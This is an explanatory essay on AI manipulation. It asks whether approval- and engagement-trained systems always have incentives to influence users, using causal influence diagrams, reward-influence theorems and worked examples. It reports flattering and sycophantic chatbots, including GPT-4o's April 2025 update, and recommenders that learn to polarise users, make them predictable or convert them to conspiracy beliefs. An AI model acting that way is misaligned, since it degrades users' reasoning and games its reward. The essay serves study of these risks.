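# Do Approval- and Engagement-Trained AI Systems Always Have Incentives to Influence Users? The Overgeneration Objection to Incentive-Based Definitions of Manipulation

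## What does it mean to say that a trained system has an incentive to influence people?

A machine learning system has an incentive to influence people when changing what they believe, want, feel or do would raise the score used to train it. AI safety researchers use this idea to explain how a chatbot or news feed could learn to manipulate its users even if no engineer intended it. Some also use it to define manipulation. The usual objection is that these definitions also cover harmless systems, and judging that objection requires some knowledge of how the training works.

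### Training on approval

A large language model starts out as a program that continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives one such model the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model adds the right name, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

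Developers turn such a program into an assistant in three steps. First, they train it further on questions paired with good answers, so that it replies instead of rambling. Next, people compare different answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any piece of text a single number estimating how good people would judge it to be. In the last step, optimisation, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns from rewards) adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

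This recipe is the best-known form of approval training: training a system to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Lambert describes it as one part of today's longer training process. Another part rewards the model only for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

ChatGPT provides an example of this loop in a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company rates responses on several signals, including whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. In an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI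 acknowledged that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also matter because they change whose reaction affects the score. When hired raters compare responses, a high score depends on what impresses those raters. Training on users' ratings makes it depend on what pleases the people in the conversation.

### Training on engagement

Engagement training aims to increase use, such as clicks, time spent and return visits. The For You timeline on X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because the company has published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced what happens when someone opens the timeline. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from strangers and from accounts the person follows. To rank them, machine learning models predict how the person will react to each post. Filters,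 some applied before ranking, remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. A final stage adds advertisements.

How the predictions become an order is a matter of simple arithmetic. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the scoring rule from the code that the company released in 2023:

$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the person reacts in way $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that the company attaches to that reaction. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. A post with a 2% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 10% chance of a like would score 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. A second post, with chances of 1%, 3% and 30%, would score 0.315. In August 2026 X published weights that cut the value of a reply to 5.0. With the other two weights held fixed, the second post would now rank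 higher, by 0.23 to 0.16. The order would change because the company changed what it counts as success, even though the posts and the reader stayed the same.

This feed involves two scores. The predictive model scores well when its forecasts are accurate, and the weighted sum uses those forecasts to favor posts that provoke reactions. In engagement training proper, a single system is rewarded for the reactions themselves. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, thought that several large platforms were considering a move towards this kind of training, using reinforcement learning on long-term measures of use. They added that a company might get some of the same effect without reinforcement learning. If engineers repeatedly retrain and retune a simple predictor and keep whichever version does best for the business, that process also selects for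 engagement.

### Incentives without desires

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say a learner has an incentive for a behaviour whenever that behaviour could improve its performance, for instance its accuracy or reward. In everyday speech an incentive works on someone who wants something, but this definition doesn't require the learner to have desires, plans or knowledge. A program that picks jokes at random has an incentive to make people laugh if laughter raises its score, even if the program never gets any funnier.

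Their leading example is a recommender whose score is its accuracy in predicting clicks. It can raise that score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. In a news recommender, Krueger and colleagues call the second route a form of cheating, though one the designers left open by specifying the end but not the means. Training on human feedback has the same gap, because a system can satisfy people's preferences by altering them until they are easy to satisfy.

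Krueger and colleagues do not think such effects are bad in themselves. For example, a collision alarm is meant to make drivers brake in time, which makes its own warnings false.

They then draw three distinctions that the word "incentive" alone obscures. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance, and otherwise *absent*. It is *revealed* to a learner that would, given enough capacity and training, come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour and *eschewed* if it does not.

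Suppose some of a feed's users are much harder to predict than others. Driving those users away would improve the feed's accuracy, so there is an incentive to drive them away. A training algorithm that doesn't account for how today's recommendations affect who comes back tomorrow hides this incentive. Now suppose the engineers train many copies of the recommender side by side and regularly replace the worst performers with duplicates of the best. Copies that happen to have lost their hard-to-predict users will tend to survive, which reveals the incentive even though the engineers have not changed the measure of performance. Even then, the system may never pursue the incentive, because learning which recommendations drive people away could be too hard, or another strategy could improve its score more.

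Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about incentives. If a recommender leaves its users alone, the incentive may be hidden from it, or it may have lacked the capacity, data or luck to find a way to influence them. Krueger and colleagues built very small test environments to tell these cases apart. Manipulative behaviour does not prove an incentive either, since a system can produce it by accident. Carroll and colleagues note that even a network with random, untrained settings could in principle do so, though this is extremely unlikely.

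### Influence, persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

Influence is the broadest of these terms. It covers any change, good or bad, that a system causes in a person's beliefs, preferences, feelings or behaviour.

Suppose someone wants a traveller to stay rather than board a plane. Showing the traveller an accurate storm forecast and leaving the decision open is rational persuasion, which uses reasons and evidence that the other person can examine. Falsely announcing that the flight has been cancelled is deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief. Coercion leaves the traveller only one acceptable option, for example through a serious threat, but doesn't impair their reasoning. Manipulation bypasses or degrades a person's capacity to reason, and it doesn't require falsehood. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a manipulator who wants to keep someone off a plane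 talks about real recent crashes.

Researchers differ on how persuasion relates to manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a belief or a behaviour, which makes manipulation one kind of persuasion. Carroll and colleagues treat the two as mutually exclusive, so a person who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is persuaded, not manipulated. Both groups class deception as a special case of manipulation. The distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion matters most and is the least settled. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over a hundred experts helped prepare, calls it contentious in practice.

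### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues break definitions of manipulation into four components, which they call axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do not offer a definition of their own. One of their examples, a recommender that draws people into a very long video series, can involve all four. Viewers who began watching for enjoyment keep going because they have already put in so many hours.

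If the recommender's reward is watch time, it clearly has an *incentive* to keep people watching. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has *intent* when its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They use the term to distinguish systems that reliably act on their incentives from a system that recommended the long series by chance while trying things out, and they make no claim about machine minds. *Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Most viewers know that software chose the next episode, but far fewer know that it may have done so because people hate to abandon what they have started.

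*Harm* is the hardest of the four to assess. A lost weekend looks like a harm, but the same technique might help someone finish a statistics course. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation, where registrations rise greatly if people are donors unless they opt out. This default exploits inertia and arguably does good, though one could reply that it still overrides people's deliberation. Akbulut and colleagues provide terms for that reply by distinguishing process harm, the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, from outcome harm, the damage that follows. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm but only sometimes outcome harm.

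A definition can require any combination of the four. Susser and colleagues require intent and covertness in their account of manipulation between humans, which Carroll and colleagues review. Machine learning researchers have more often started from the incentive.

### Why researchers turned to incentives

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues give the clearest version of the reasoning in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), written at the AI company DeepMind. They wanted to define when a language system manipulates someone, but a definition based on intent seemed unworkable. Nobody knew how to express mathematically that a system is trying to do something, and asking the system would not help because nobody could tell whether to trust its answer.

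Kenton and colleagues define manipulation by benefit to the system rather than by intent. They call a system's message manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the message bypassed their rational deliberation, left them in a faulty mental state, or pressured them by threatening a penalty. "Benefit" can simply mean a higher reward or a lower loss (the error that training reduces). They adapted their companion definition of deception from biologists who study animal signals. They note that biologists have to infer what benefits an animal from its evolutionary fitness, whereas an AI system's designers chose its objective and can look it up. Requiring a benefit also distinguishes manipulation that the objective systematically encourages from a mistake.

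Studying incentives is also useful in practice, because an engineer who can change what a system gets rewarded for, or what its training algorithm can detect, may discourage a whole family of strategies without foreseeing any particular one. Krueger and colleagues give this as a main reason for studying incentives. Carroll and colleagues think that a system can have an incentive without manipulating anyone, but they still expect training incentives to account for a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice.

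Identifying an incentive from the training setup is harder than it sounds, though. Carroll and colleagues argue, against Kenton and colleagues, that looking at the objective alone isn't enough, because a language model can also pick up manipulative habits from the novels and web pages in its training text. Outsiders often can't see the setup either. Bekavac and Mayer audited a version of X's released code and found 13 places where the running system depends on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release. The parts that rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Still, the reward is usually known in rough outline, unlike the machine's intentions.

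Incentives to influence people turn up almost everywhere. Carroll and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. Its reward rises as the student learns, so it has an incentive to change what the student believes, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. A definition that calls every system with such an incentive manipulative puts the maths tutor in the same class as a feed that exploits its users' compulsions to keep them scrolling. The overgeneration objection is that such a definition includes cases it should leave out.

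## Why does almost every system rewarded by human reactions have this incentive?

The maths tutor and the compulsive feed fall into the same class because people's reactions determine both systems' scores. Researchers have a formal tool for tracing how a system's actions affect its score through a person. With it, they can show in a few lines that almost every system scored this way has an incentive to influence users. How much this result means is harder to settle, because it depends on how one defines "incentive" and "influence".

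### Drawing a reward as a graph

The tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph of a system's decisions, the variables they affect and its reward. The version in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) has three kinds of node: decision nodes for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what its training maximises, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node marks something the system can observe before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

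One of their examples is a recommender that picks a series of posts for a user. Its designers want it to get clicks by matching posts to the user's interests, not by showing polarising posts that make the user click more predictably.

Their diagram has five nodes. The user's original opinions shape a model of those opinions, which the recommender consults when it chooses the posts. The posts affect clicks directly. Together with the original opinions, they also determine the user's *influenced* opinions, which affect clicks as well. Two routes therefore lead from the decision to the reward:

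$$\text{posts} \to \text{clicks} \qquad\qquad \text{posts} \to \text{influenced opinions} \to \text{clicks}$$

The designers had the direct route in mind. The detour through the user's opinions exists whether or not they thought of it.

### What counts as an incentive on a variable

Under an earlier reading of these diagrams, a system had an incentive on any variable it would benefit from controlling, even one it could not influence. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that a chess program would then always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause this. Similarly, a recommender might get more clicks if it could set the user's original opinions, but those were in place before it chose anything.

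The *instrumental control incentive* adds the missing requirement: the system's decision must affect its expected reward by way of the variable. Let $D$ be the decision, $X$ the variable in question, $U$ the total reward, and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ whatever the system observes before choosing. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would have taken if the decision had been $d$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ (every way of choosing that maximises expected reward),

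$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

The right-hand side is the reward the system expects when it makes its best decision. The left-hand side is the reward it expects when it makes that same decision but $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. Carey and colleagues state explicitly in their version that the incentive exists if the two sides differ for at least one $d$.

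Suppose the recommender's best choice is to show political posts. Now suppose the user sees those same posts but has the opinions that apolitical posts would have left them with. If this changes the expected number of clicks, the recommender has an incentive to influence the user's opinions. The posts' direct effect on clicks is the same in both cases, so any difference comes from the change in the user's opinions.

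Checking the inequality requires numbers, which are seldom available. Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone settles a weaker question. Their Theorem 18 covers diagrams with a single decision, which can stand for the choice of a whole policy. Such a diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

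Half of the proof is short. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, then the decision cannot change $X$, so $X_d = X$. If no path leads from $X$ to $U$, then changing $X$ does not change the reward. In both cases, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

The other half needs only one set of numbers that fits the graph and produces the incentive. Suppose the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and the reward equals the last variable. The best decision is 1, which gives a reward of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under decision 0, the reward would drop to 0.

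In the recommender's diagram, only the clicks and the influenced opinions lie on a path of this kind. Everitt and colleagues suggest how the incentive on opinions might affect which posts the system shows. If emotional users are easier to predict, posts that stir up strong emotions could raise the click rate.

### Why the path runs through a person

Clicks, ratings and renewed subscriptions are all things people do. If a system's output had no effect on the reaction that earns its reward, training could not improve the system. In any such system that can learn, the output must therefore affect the reaction, so the system admits an incentive to influence that reaction. This follows fairly trivially from how the reward is defined.

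The incentive requires two more arrows. The output must be able to change what the person thinks or feels, and what they think or feel must affect how they react. It would be strange if either arrow were missing. People click on a headline because it made them curious, and they rate an answer after forming some view of it. This is as true of an accurate weather service as of a tabloid feed.

Carey and colleagues' running example shows how ordinary such incentives are. A lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects attendance, which in turn affects test scores. Because the lecturer wants high scores, they have an incentive to influence both attendance and scores, but nobody would call them manipulative for that. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to influence illness because the decision can't affect it.

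Applying the criterion requires knowing which variables affect which. Everitt and colleagues are somewhat reassured that these relationships often follow from design choices. That helps less when the reward depends on people. Designers can decide to reward clicks, but whether posts change opinions depends on the users.

### A tutor and a flatterer

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the incentive cannot separate good influence from bad. A tutoring chatbot can give a student a bare answer or an explanation. The student always understands after an explanation and never after a bare answer. A student who understands gives a good rating with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't gives it with probability 0.5. The system's reward is 1 for a good rating and 0 otherwise. The explanation affects the rating only through understanding.

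The best policy is to explain, and its expected reward is 0.9. Now leave the explanation in place but give the student the understanding that a bare answer would have produced, which is none. The expected reward falls to 0.5. So

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] = 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4,$$

and the tutor has an instrumental control incentive on the student's understanding.

The second chatbot gives a bare answer and can add a compliment, which always puts the student in a good mood. Students in a good mood give a good rating with probability 0.9, and other students do so with probability 0.5, so the best policy is to flatter. If the chatbot gave the compliment but the student's mood stayed as it would have been without one, the expected reward would again fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The chatbot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the student's mood.

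The two calculations are the same except that one uses "mood" where the other uses "understanding". Their inputs are a graph, some probabilities and a reward. Neither calculation includes the fact that the student can check an explanation against the next exercise, or that the student would probably be annoyed to learn why the chatbot kept giving compliments. A definition of manipulation that consists of this test alone must therefore classify either both chatbots as manipulative or neither.

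### How far "always" holds

Theorem 18 is about whether a graph "admits" an incentive, which means that *some* set of numbers that fits the graph produces one. It doesn't show that every system with that graph has the incentive. For example, the flatterer's graph also fits the case where students give a good rating with probability 0.5 whatever their mood. The path is still there, but the gap is zero, so there is no incentive.

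A system's incentives also depend on its power over people, as Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on manipulation. If its outputs barely affect anyone, it will probably have no incentive to influence people, because doing so would be impossible or too difficult to be worthwhile. It will often have that incentive if it can influence them easily.

Under the formal definition, they are right about the impossible case but not about the merely difficult one. Suppose the tutor's explanations work on only one student in a hundred, while their length annoys everyone and lowers the chance of a good rating by 0.01. Explaining now has an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.004 − 0.01 = 0.494, and a bare answer has 0.5, so the best policy is to give the bare answer. But if the student had the understanding that an explanation would have produced, the bare answer's expected reward would be 0.504.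 The incentive on understanding is therefore present, even though the best policy does not try to improve understanding. Because the definition counts any difference in expected reward, however small, nearly every such system has the incentive, and finding it tells an engineer little.

Everitt and colleagues concede that their results depend only on the structure of the graph, so the results don't help with comparisons such as which of two incentives is stronger. A feed that gains a thousandth of a click from making people angry and a feed that depends on anger for half its traffic can have the same graph.

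A less obvious exception arises because the inequality must hold for *every* optimal policy. Suppose a chatbot can explain, flatter or give a bare answer, and a student who understands the answer, feels good, or both gives a good rating with probability 0.9. Always explaining and always flattering are then both optimal. When the chatbot explains, changing the student's mood doesn't affect the rating, and when it flatters, changing their understanding doesn't either. The chatbot therefore has no instrumental control incentive on either variable, although both lie on a path to the reward and the student is easy to influence. This result depends on an exact tie. If flattery earned a good rating with probability 0.91, always flattering would be the only optimal policy, and the incentive on mood would return.

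A system can have an incentive to get clicks without having an incentive to change anyone's beliefs or preferences. A shop that advertises umbrellas on a wet morning can get clicks from people who already wanted one. Carroll and colleagues adapt a diagram by Evans and Kasirzadeh that shows the difference by dividing the recommender's work into steps. At each step, the recommender observes the user's current state, chooses posts and collects a reward, and the posts also affect the user's next state. If the recommender maximises the sum of its rewards, it has an incentive to steer the user into states where later rewards are easier to get. If it maximises only the immediate reward, and the user's current state is already fixed, the best it can do is choose posts that suit that state.

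The claim that systems rewarded by human reactions always have an incentive to influence people is close to true when "influence" includes getting someone to click. Showing an incentive to cause lasting changes in what people believe or want requires more arrows in the diagram and a decision about what its nodes represent. Carroll and colleagues warn that the right nodes and arrows for a training setup are often ambiguous, and that a person's preferences are hard to separate from their beliefs. An analyst who draws one node called "user state" will find an incentive on it, but that alone doesn't show whether the system stands to gain from changing the user's passing mood or their politics.

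When a chatbot is trained on approval, a reward model scores its answers during the optimisation step, so a diagram of that step, read strictly, has no path through a person. Everitt and colleagues propose a similar arrangement to remove the incentive to influence users' opinions. But the reward model was trained on the judgments of people who had read the answers they rated, so if flattery swayed them, the model scores flattery highly. And if the developers then collect new ratings of the chatbot's answers and retrain on them, a diagram of the whole cycle does have a path through people.

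### Incentives to change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses lasting change directly. It starts from the observation that alignment methods usually treat a person's preferences as fixed, although the system may be changing them. In its model, a person is at each moment in a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same person can score an action highly today and poorly next month.

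To say that a system changed someone, one needs a baseline. Theirs is an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing and the person develops as they otherwise would. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of states that the person passes through. An objective creates an incentive for reward influence if, for every policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal for it,

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

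In words, the system cannot do its best without changing how the person's reward function evolves.

Carroll and colleagues describe the 2024 definition as broader than the earlier ones based on causal influence diagrams, mainly because it includes side effects. They imagine a system rewarded for behaving as randomly as possible. Its reward doesn't depend on people, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them. But if its random behaviour happens to change people, it has an incentive for reward influence. The 2024 definition is also narrower in one respect. The tutor whose explanations were not worth the effort had an instrumental control incentive on understanding. If bare answers are the default, though, its best policy is inaction, so it has no incentive for reward influence.

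Their main example concerns Bob, who may or may not become a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system can expose him to conspiracy theories, which puts or keeps him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state or leaves him there. Bob scores each action according to the state that he is in when the system takes it:

| Bob's current state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
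|---|---:|---:|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

The objective is the sum of these scores, each given by Bob as he is at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly optimise something like it, because each click reflects the user's state of mind when they click.

Bob begins in his natural state. If the system leaves him alone for $H$ steps, it earns $10H$. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it loses 100 on the first and gains 100 on each of the others, for a total of $100H - 200$. Leaving him alone earns more over one step (10 versus −100) and two steps (20 versus 0), but influencing him earns more over three steps (100 versus 30) and far more over ten (800 versus 100). With any horizon longer than two steps, the optimal policy therefore converts Bob immediately and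 keeps him converted, even though he would have rejected this in his natural state.

Theorem 1 in the same paper turns this arithmetic into a general condition. It covers finite models in which nothing happens by chance, the person has two possible states, and a particular action moves them irreversibly from the original state to the influenced one. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step in the long run. Suppose some policy earns a higher average from the influenced person than any policy can earn without influencing them:

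$$\bar r(\text{after influence}) - \max_{\text{no influence}} \bar r > \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a fixed positive amount. Then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy influences the person. The reason is that reaching the influenced state has a one-off cost, while the advantage of having reached it grows with every step. Bob falls outside the theorem because he reverts when the system stops. If his conversion were permanent it would apply directly, with an advantage of 90 per step.

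Carroll and colleagues call these conditions weak and say that when they hold, the incentive will "always" appear over long enough horizons. The condition on average reward matters most, however. If Bob scored everything at −100 after being influenced, influencing him would not be worthwhile over any horizon. The theorem requires a reachable state in which the person gives the system higher scores. For clicks and watch time, such a state seems very likely to exist, since few people already use a product as much as they could. It is less obvious for a system whose users already give it nearly full marks.

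A defender of real-time reward could reply that converting Bob is right if his numbers are right, because he ends up with more of what he values. Carroll and colleagues answer that summing the scores assumes the later Bob's points are comparable with the earlier Bob's, which is contested. Letting the natural Bob object more strongly wouldn't help, because the influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

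Another of their examples shows the problem with adding up such scores more clearly. In one state, a person gives the system 5 for leaving them alone and 0 for influencing them. In the influenced state, they give 25 and 20. They prefer being left alone by the same margin in both states, but they give much higher scores in the influenced state. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The optimal policy therefore influences the person at every step except the last, against their preference in both states.

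Approval training can make influence optimal over a shorter horizon, because people often judge an answer after it has affected them. If only the final Bob's opinion counts, the earlier −100 is left out of the total. A single exposure converts him, and he then gives it 100, compared with the 10 he would have given inaction, so influence is optimal even over one step. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training language models on human comparisons can be seen as close to this objective under simplifying assumptions. On this view, flattery, an authoritative tone and the omission of awkward facts are all ways of winning over the person who will compare the answers.

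For systems that optimise real-time reward, short horizons can also lead to harmful influence, so Theorem 1 does not imply that engineers should always keep them short. A system with a horizon of one or two steps leaves Bob alone, but a recommender that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait to a user who still trusts it. A misleading headline earns more engagement now than honest news does, but it leaves the user disillusioned and less engaged later. With a longer horizon, the later losses count, and the recommender serves honest news instead. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

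The clickbait recommender also shows how much the two definitions can differ. Its one-step reward is the click on the current headline, and the user's later disillusionment doesn't affect that click. The recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the user's trust. It reduces that trust as a side effect, which is the kind of change the 2024 definition was designed to include.

An engineer who extends a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait could make habit-forming strategies optimal, because a recommender cannot make someone addicted in a single step but might over many.

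It isn't always clear what a system's horizon is, either. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how much the user would watch over the whole session. Its horizon was one choice, but the watch time it predicted depended on the rest of the session, including its own later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying such a system, collecting new data and retraining the predictor amounts to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With accurate enough predictions, it converges on the policy that is best over the full session. On real platforms, however, predictions are poor, users change for other reasons, and engineers filter and reorder the results. Nobody had yet studied how much these complications weaken such a system's ability to influence people.

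## What is wrong with calling all such systems manipulative, and who defends doing so?

Nearly every system that learns from people's reactions has some incentive to influence those people. A definition of manipulation based on that incentive therefore counts nearly all of these systems as manipulative, including ones their users are glad to have. Critics take this as proof that the definition is wrong, but a few researchers have deliberately accepted a similar one.

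### The objection step by step

The overgeneration objection runs as follows. Lines 4 and 6 are conclusions, and the rest are premises.

1. A system has an incentive to influence people if changing them would raise its reward.
2. Changing people would raise the reward of nearly every system that their reactions score, including a good tutor.
3. Every system with an incentive to influence people is manipulative.
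4. So nearly every system that people's reactions score is manipulative, including a good tutor.
5. A good tutor is not manipulative.
6. So it is false that every system with an incentive to influence people is manipulative.

Line 3 is the bare incentive definition, so called because it requires nothing beyond the incentive.

Anyone who resists the argument has to give up a premise. One could tighten premise 1, so that an incentive counts only if training would teach the system to follow it, or only if the system does follow it. One could deny premise 2 by counting only lasting changes in what people believe or want, which would exclude the shop that advertises umbrellas on a wet morning. The most popular response is to replace premise 3 with a definition that also requires, for example, covertness or harm, but this accepts the objection. Finally, one could deny premise 5 and say that the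 tutor does manipulate its students, but that this isn't wrong.

Tightening "incentive" or "influence" doesn't exclude the system for ordering maths exercises that Carroll and colleagues describe. If that system works, it has learned to follow its incentive and does so, and the change in what students believe about fractions is supposed to last. Carroll and colleagues use the example against a stricter definition than the bare one, on which all *intentional* influence is manipulative. A system that works out which exercise will best help a student progress has intent in their sense, because it plans around how its choice will affect its objective. The example is therefore a counterexample to the stricter definition, and also to the bare one, which requires only an incentive.

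They also point out that people can consent to influence. A student who opens a maths app wants it to change what they believe about fractions, but has probably not agreed to become anxious about missing a day. Both changes might raise the app's reward, and under the bare definition both count equally as manipulation.

### The cost of a label that fits everything

Suppose a journalist calls a feed manipulative and means only that it would score better if its users changed. The company can correctly reply that the same is true of a spelling app. That reply doesn't answer the more specific charge that the feed exploits people's reluctance to abandon a series they have started. But this charge is about how the feed influences people, so the journalist can't justify blaming anyone by citing the incentive alone.

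Lawmakers would have a similar problem. Under this definition, a ban on manipulative systems would either outlaw tutors or need so many exemptions that they, rather than the definition, would determine what was banned. Similarly, in financial markets, traders often profit when prices move their way, and a large enough trade moves the price, so a rule against profiting from one's own influence on prices would catch a lot of ordinary business. Carroll and colleagues report that regulators who work from general principles look instead for behaviour that gives a false sense of supply and demand, and so of price. Even that approach leaves room for dispute, since US law requires intent, UK law does not, and nobody has given a consistent reason why some trading practices are legal and others aren't.

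Calling all such systems manipulative can lead engineers to choose the wrong fix. Carroll and colleagues describe several ways to deal with an incentive to influence people. Designers can restrict what the system is able to do, penalise influence heavily, or hide the incentive by training the system on a deliberately inaccurate model of the world, in which its outputs have no effect on certain parts of the user's state. Hiding the incentive might be a good way to stop a news feed from learning to shift users' political opinions. But a maths tutor trained on the assumption that exercises never change what students know would have no incentive to teach them anything.

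The definition becomes broader still if one infers a system's incentives from its behaviour instead of its training. An early draft of Carroll and colleagues' paper proposed a definition that the published version dropped: a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" were there to cover systems that manipulate people without any training incentive to do so. The draft then pointed out a difficulty. For any behaviour $x$, one can write down an objective

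$$f(x) = 1, \qquad f(y) = 0 \ \text{ for every } y \neq x,$$

under which $x$ is the best thing to do. Every system therefore acts as if it were pursuing some incentive. One remedy in the draft was to count only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. "Keep users watching" is a short description of a great many recommendations. An objective that has to single out one odd recommendation to one person is about as long as the behaviour it describes, so it wouldn't count.

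### Does anyone hold the bare definition?

Carroll and colleagues attribute the view that all intentional influence is manipulative to Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's paper on hidden incentives and to Evans and Kasirzadeh's *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). The attribution fits the second paper much better than the first.

Krueger and colleagues don't define manipulation, and they don't treat all influence as suspect. They say in a footnote that they would not want to prevent people's preferences from changing "naturally", for example because of good arguments or evidence. For this reason they often prefer a system with no incentive to change preferences to a system with an incentive to preserve them. (A system of the latter kind could gain by keeping good arguments away from people.)

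They judge the changes an algorithm causes by whether those changes fit its goal. A collision alarm that changes how people drive serves the goal of reducing crashes, but a news recommender that makes its readers easier to predict does not serve the goal of predicting the interests they already had. The maths tutor passes this test easily.

Oddly, Krueger also co-wrote the 2023 paper that attributes the stricter view to the 2020 one. The attribution may stem from the 2020 paper's wording, which refers to manipulating users' interests and preferences without specifying when a change counts as manipulation.

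Evans and Kasirzadeh come much closer to the bare definition. They study recommenders trained by reinforcement learning and use the term "user tampering" for the manipulation of users' opinions, preferences and beliefs to increase engagement. Let $\theta_t$ stand for a user's preferences, opinions and interests at time $t$, which the recommender can't observe directly. User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect $\theta_t$ at some time, meaning that it can change $\theta_t$ and that some such change would raise its expected reward. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if in at least one state $s$

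$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the recommender learned, and $\pi'$ is the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on $\theta$.

Neither definition mentions harm, secrecy or consent. Suppose a video service uses such a recommender to queue maths lectures, and viewers watch more once they understand the basics and become interested. If lectures had no effect on anyone's interests, training would almost certainly have led to a different queue. The recommender therefore exploits user tampering, just as it would if it had learned to radicalise its viewers.

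The paper's own examples go nearly as far. In one, a recommender gets people interested in basketball so that they will respond to a drinks advert featuring the sport. In another, it gets people with no interest in a singer to become fans, because posts about that singer attract a lot of engagement. Evans and Kasirzadeh present both as further possible forms of user tampering, without asking whether the new fans mind.

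They call some influence desirable, but they mean influence on the recommender's record of how its recent posts have performed. The system may try to get clicks, as long as it doesn't get them by changing the person who clicks. Carroll and colleagues' attribution is therefore about right for the 2021 text, the version they cite, if "influence" covers only changes in what people think and want. It is too strong if the word also covers getting someone to click.

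### A definition that is wide on purpose

Kenton and colleagues defend the breadth of their definition. It requires both that a person's response to a message benefits the system and that the response results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or the threat of a penalty.

The incentive bears only on the benefit condition, which nearly every helpful answer from an approval-trained chatbot meets. The list of causes is what separates manipulative answers from the rest. A tutor who gets a good rating because an explanation made sense has not bypassed the student's reasoning, tricked the student or applied pressure, so the tutor does not count as manipulative. A chatbot that earns its ratings with compliments probably does, since charming people with praise is the first item on Kenton and colleagues' list of behaviours that might count as manipulative. They would therefore reject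 premise 3, like most other researchers.

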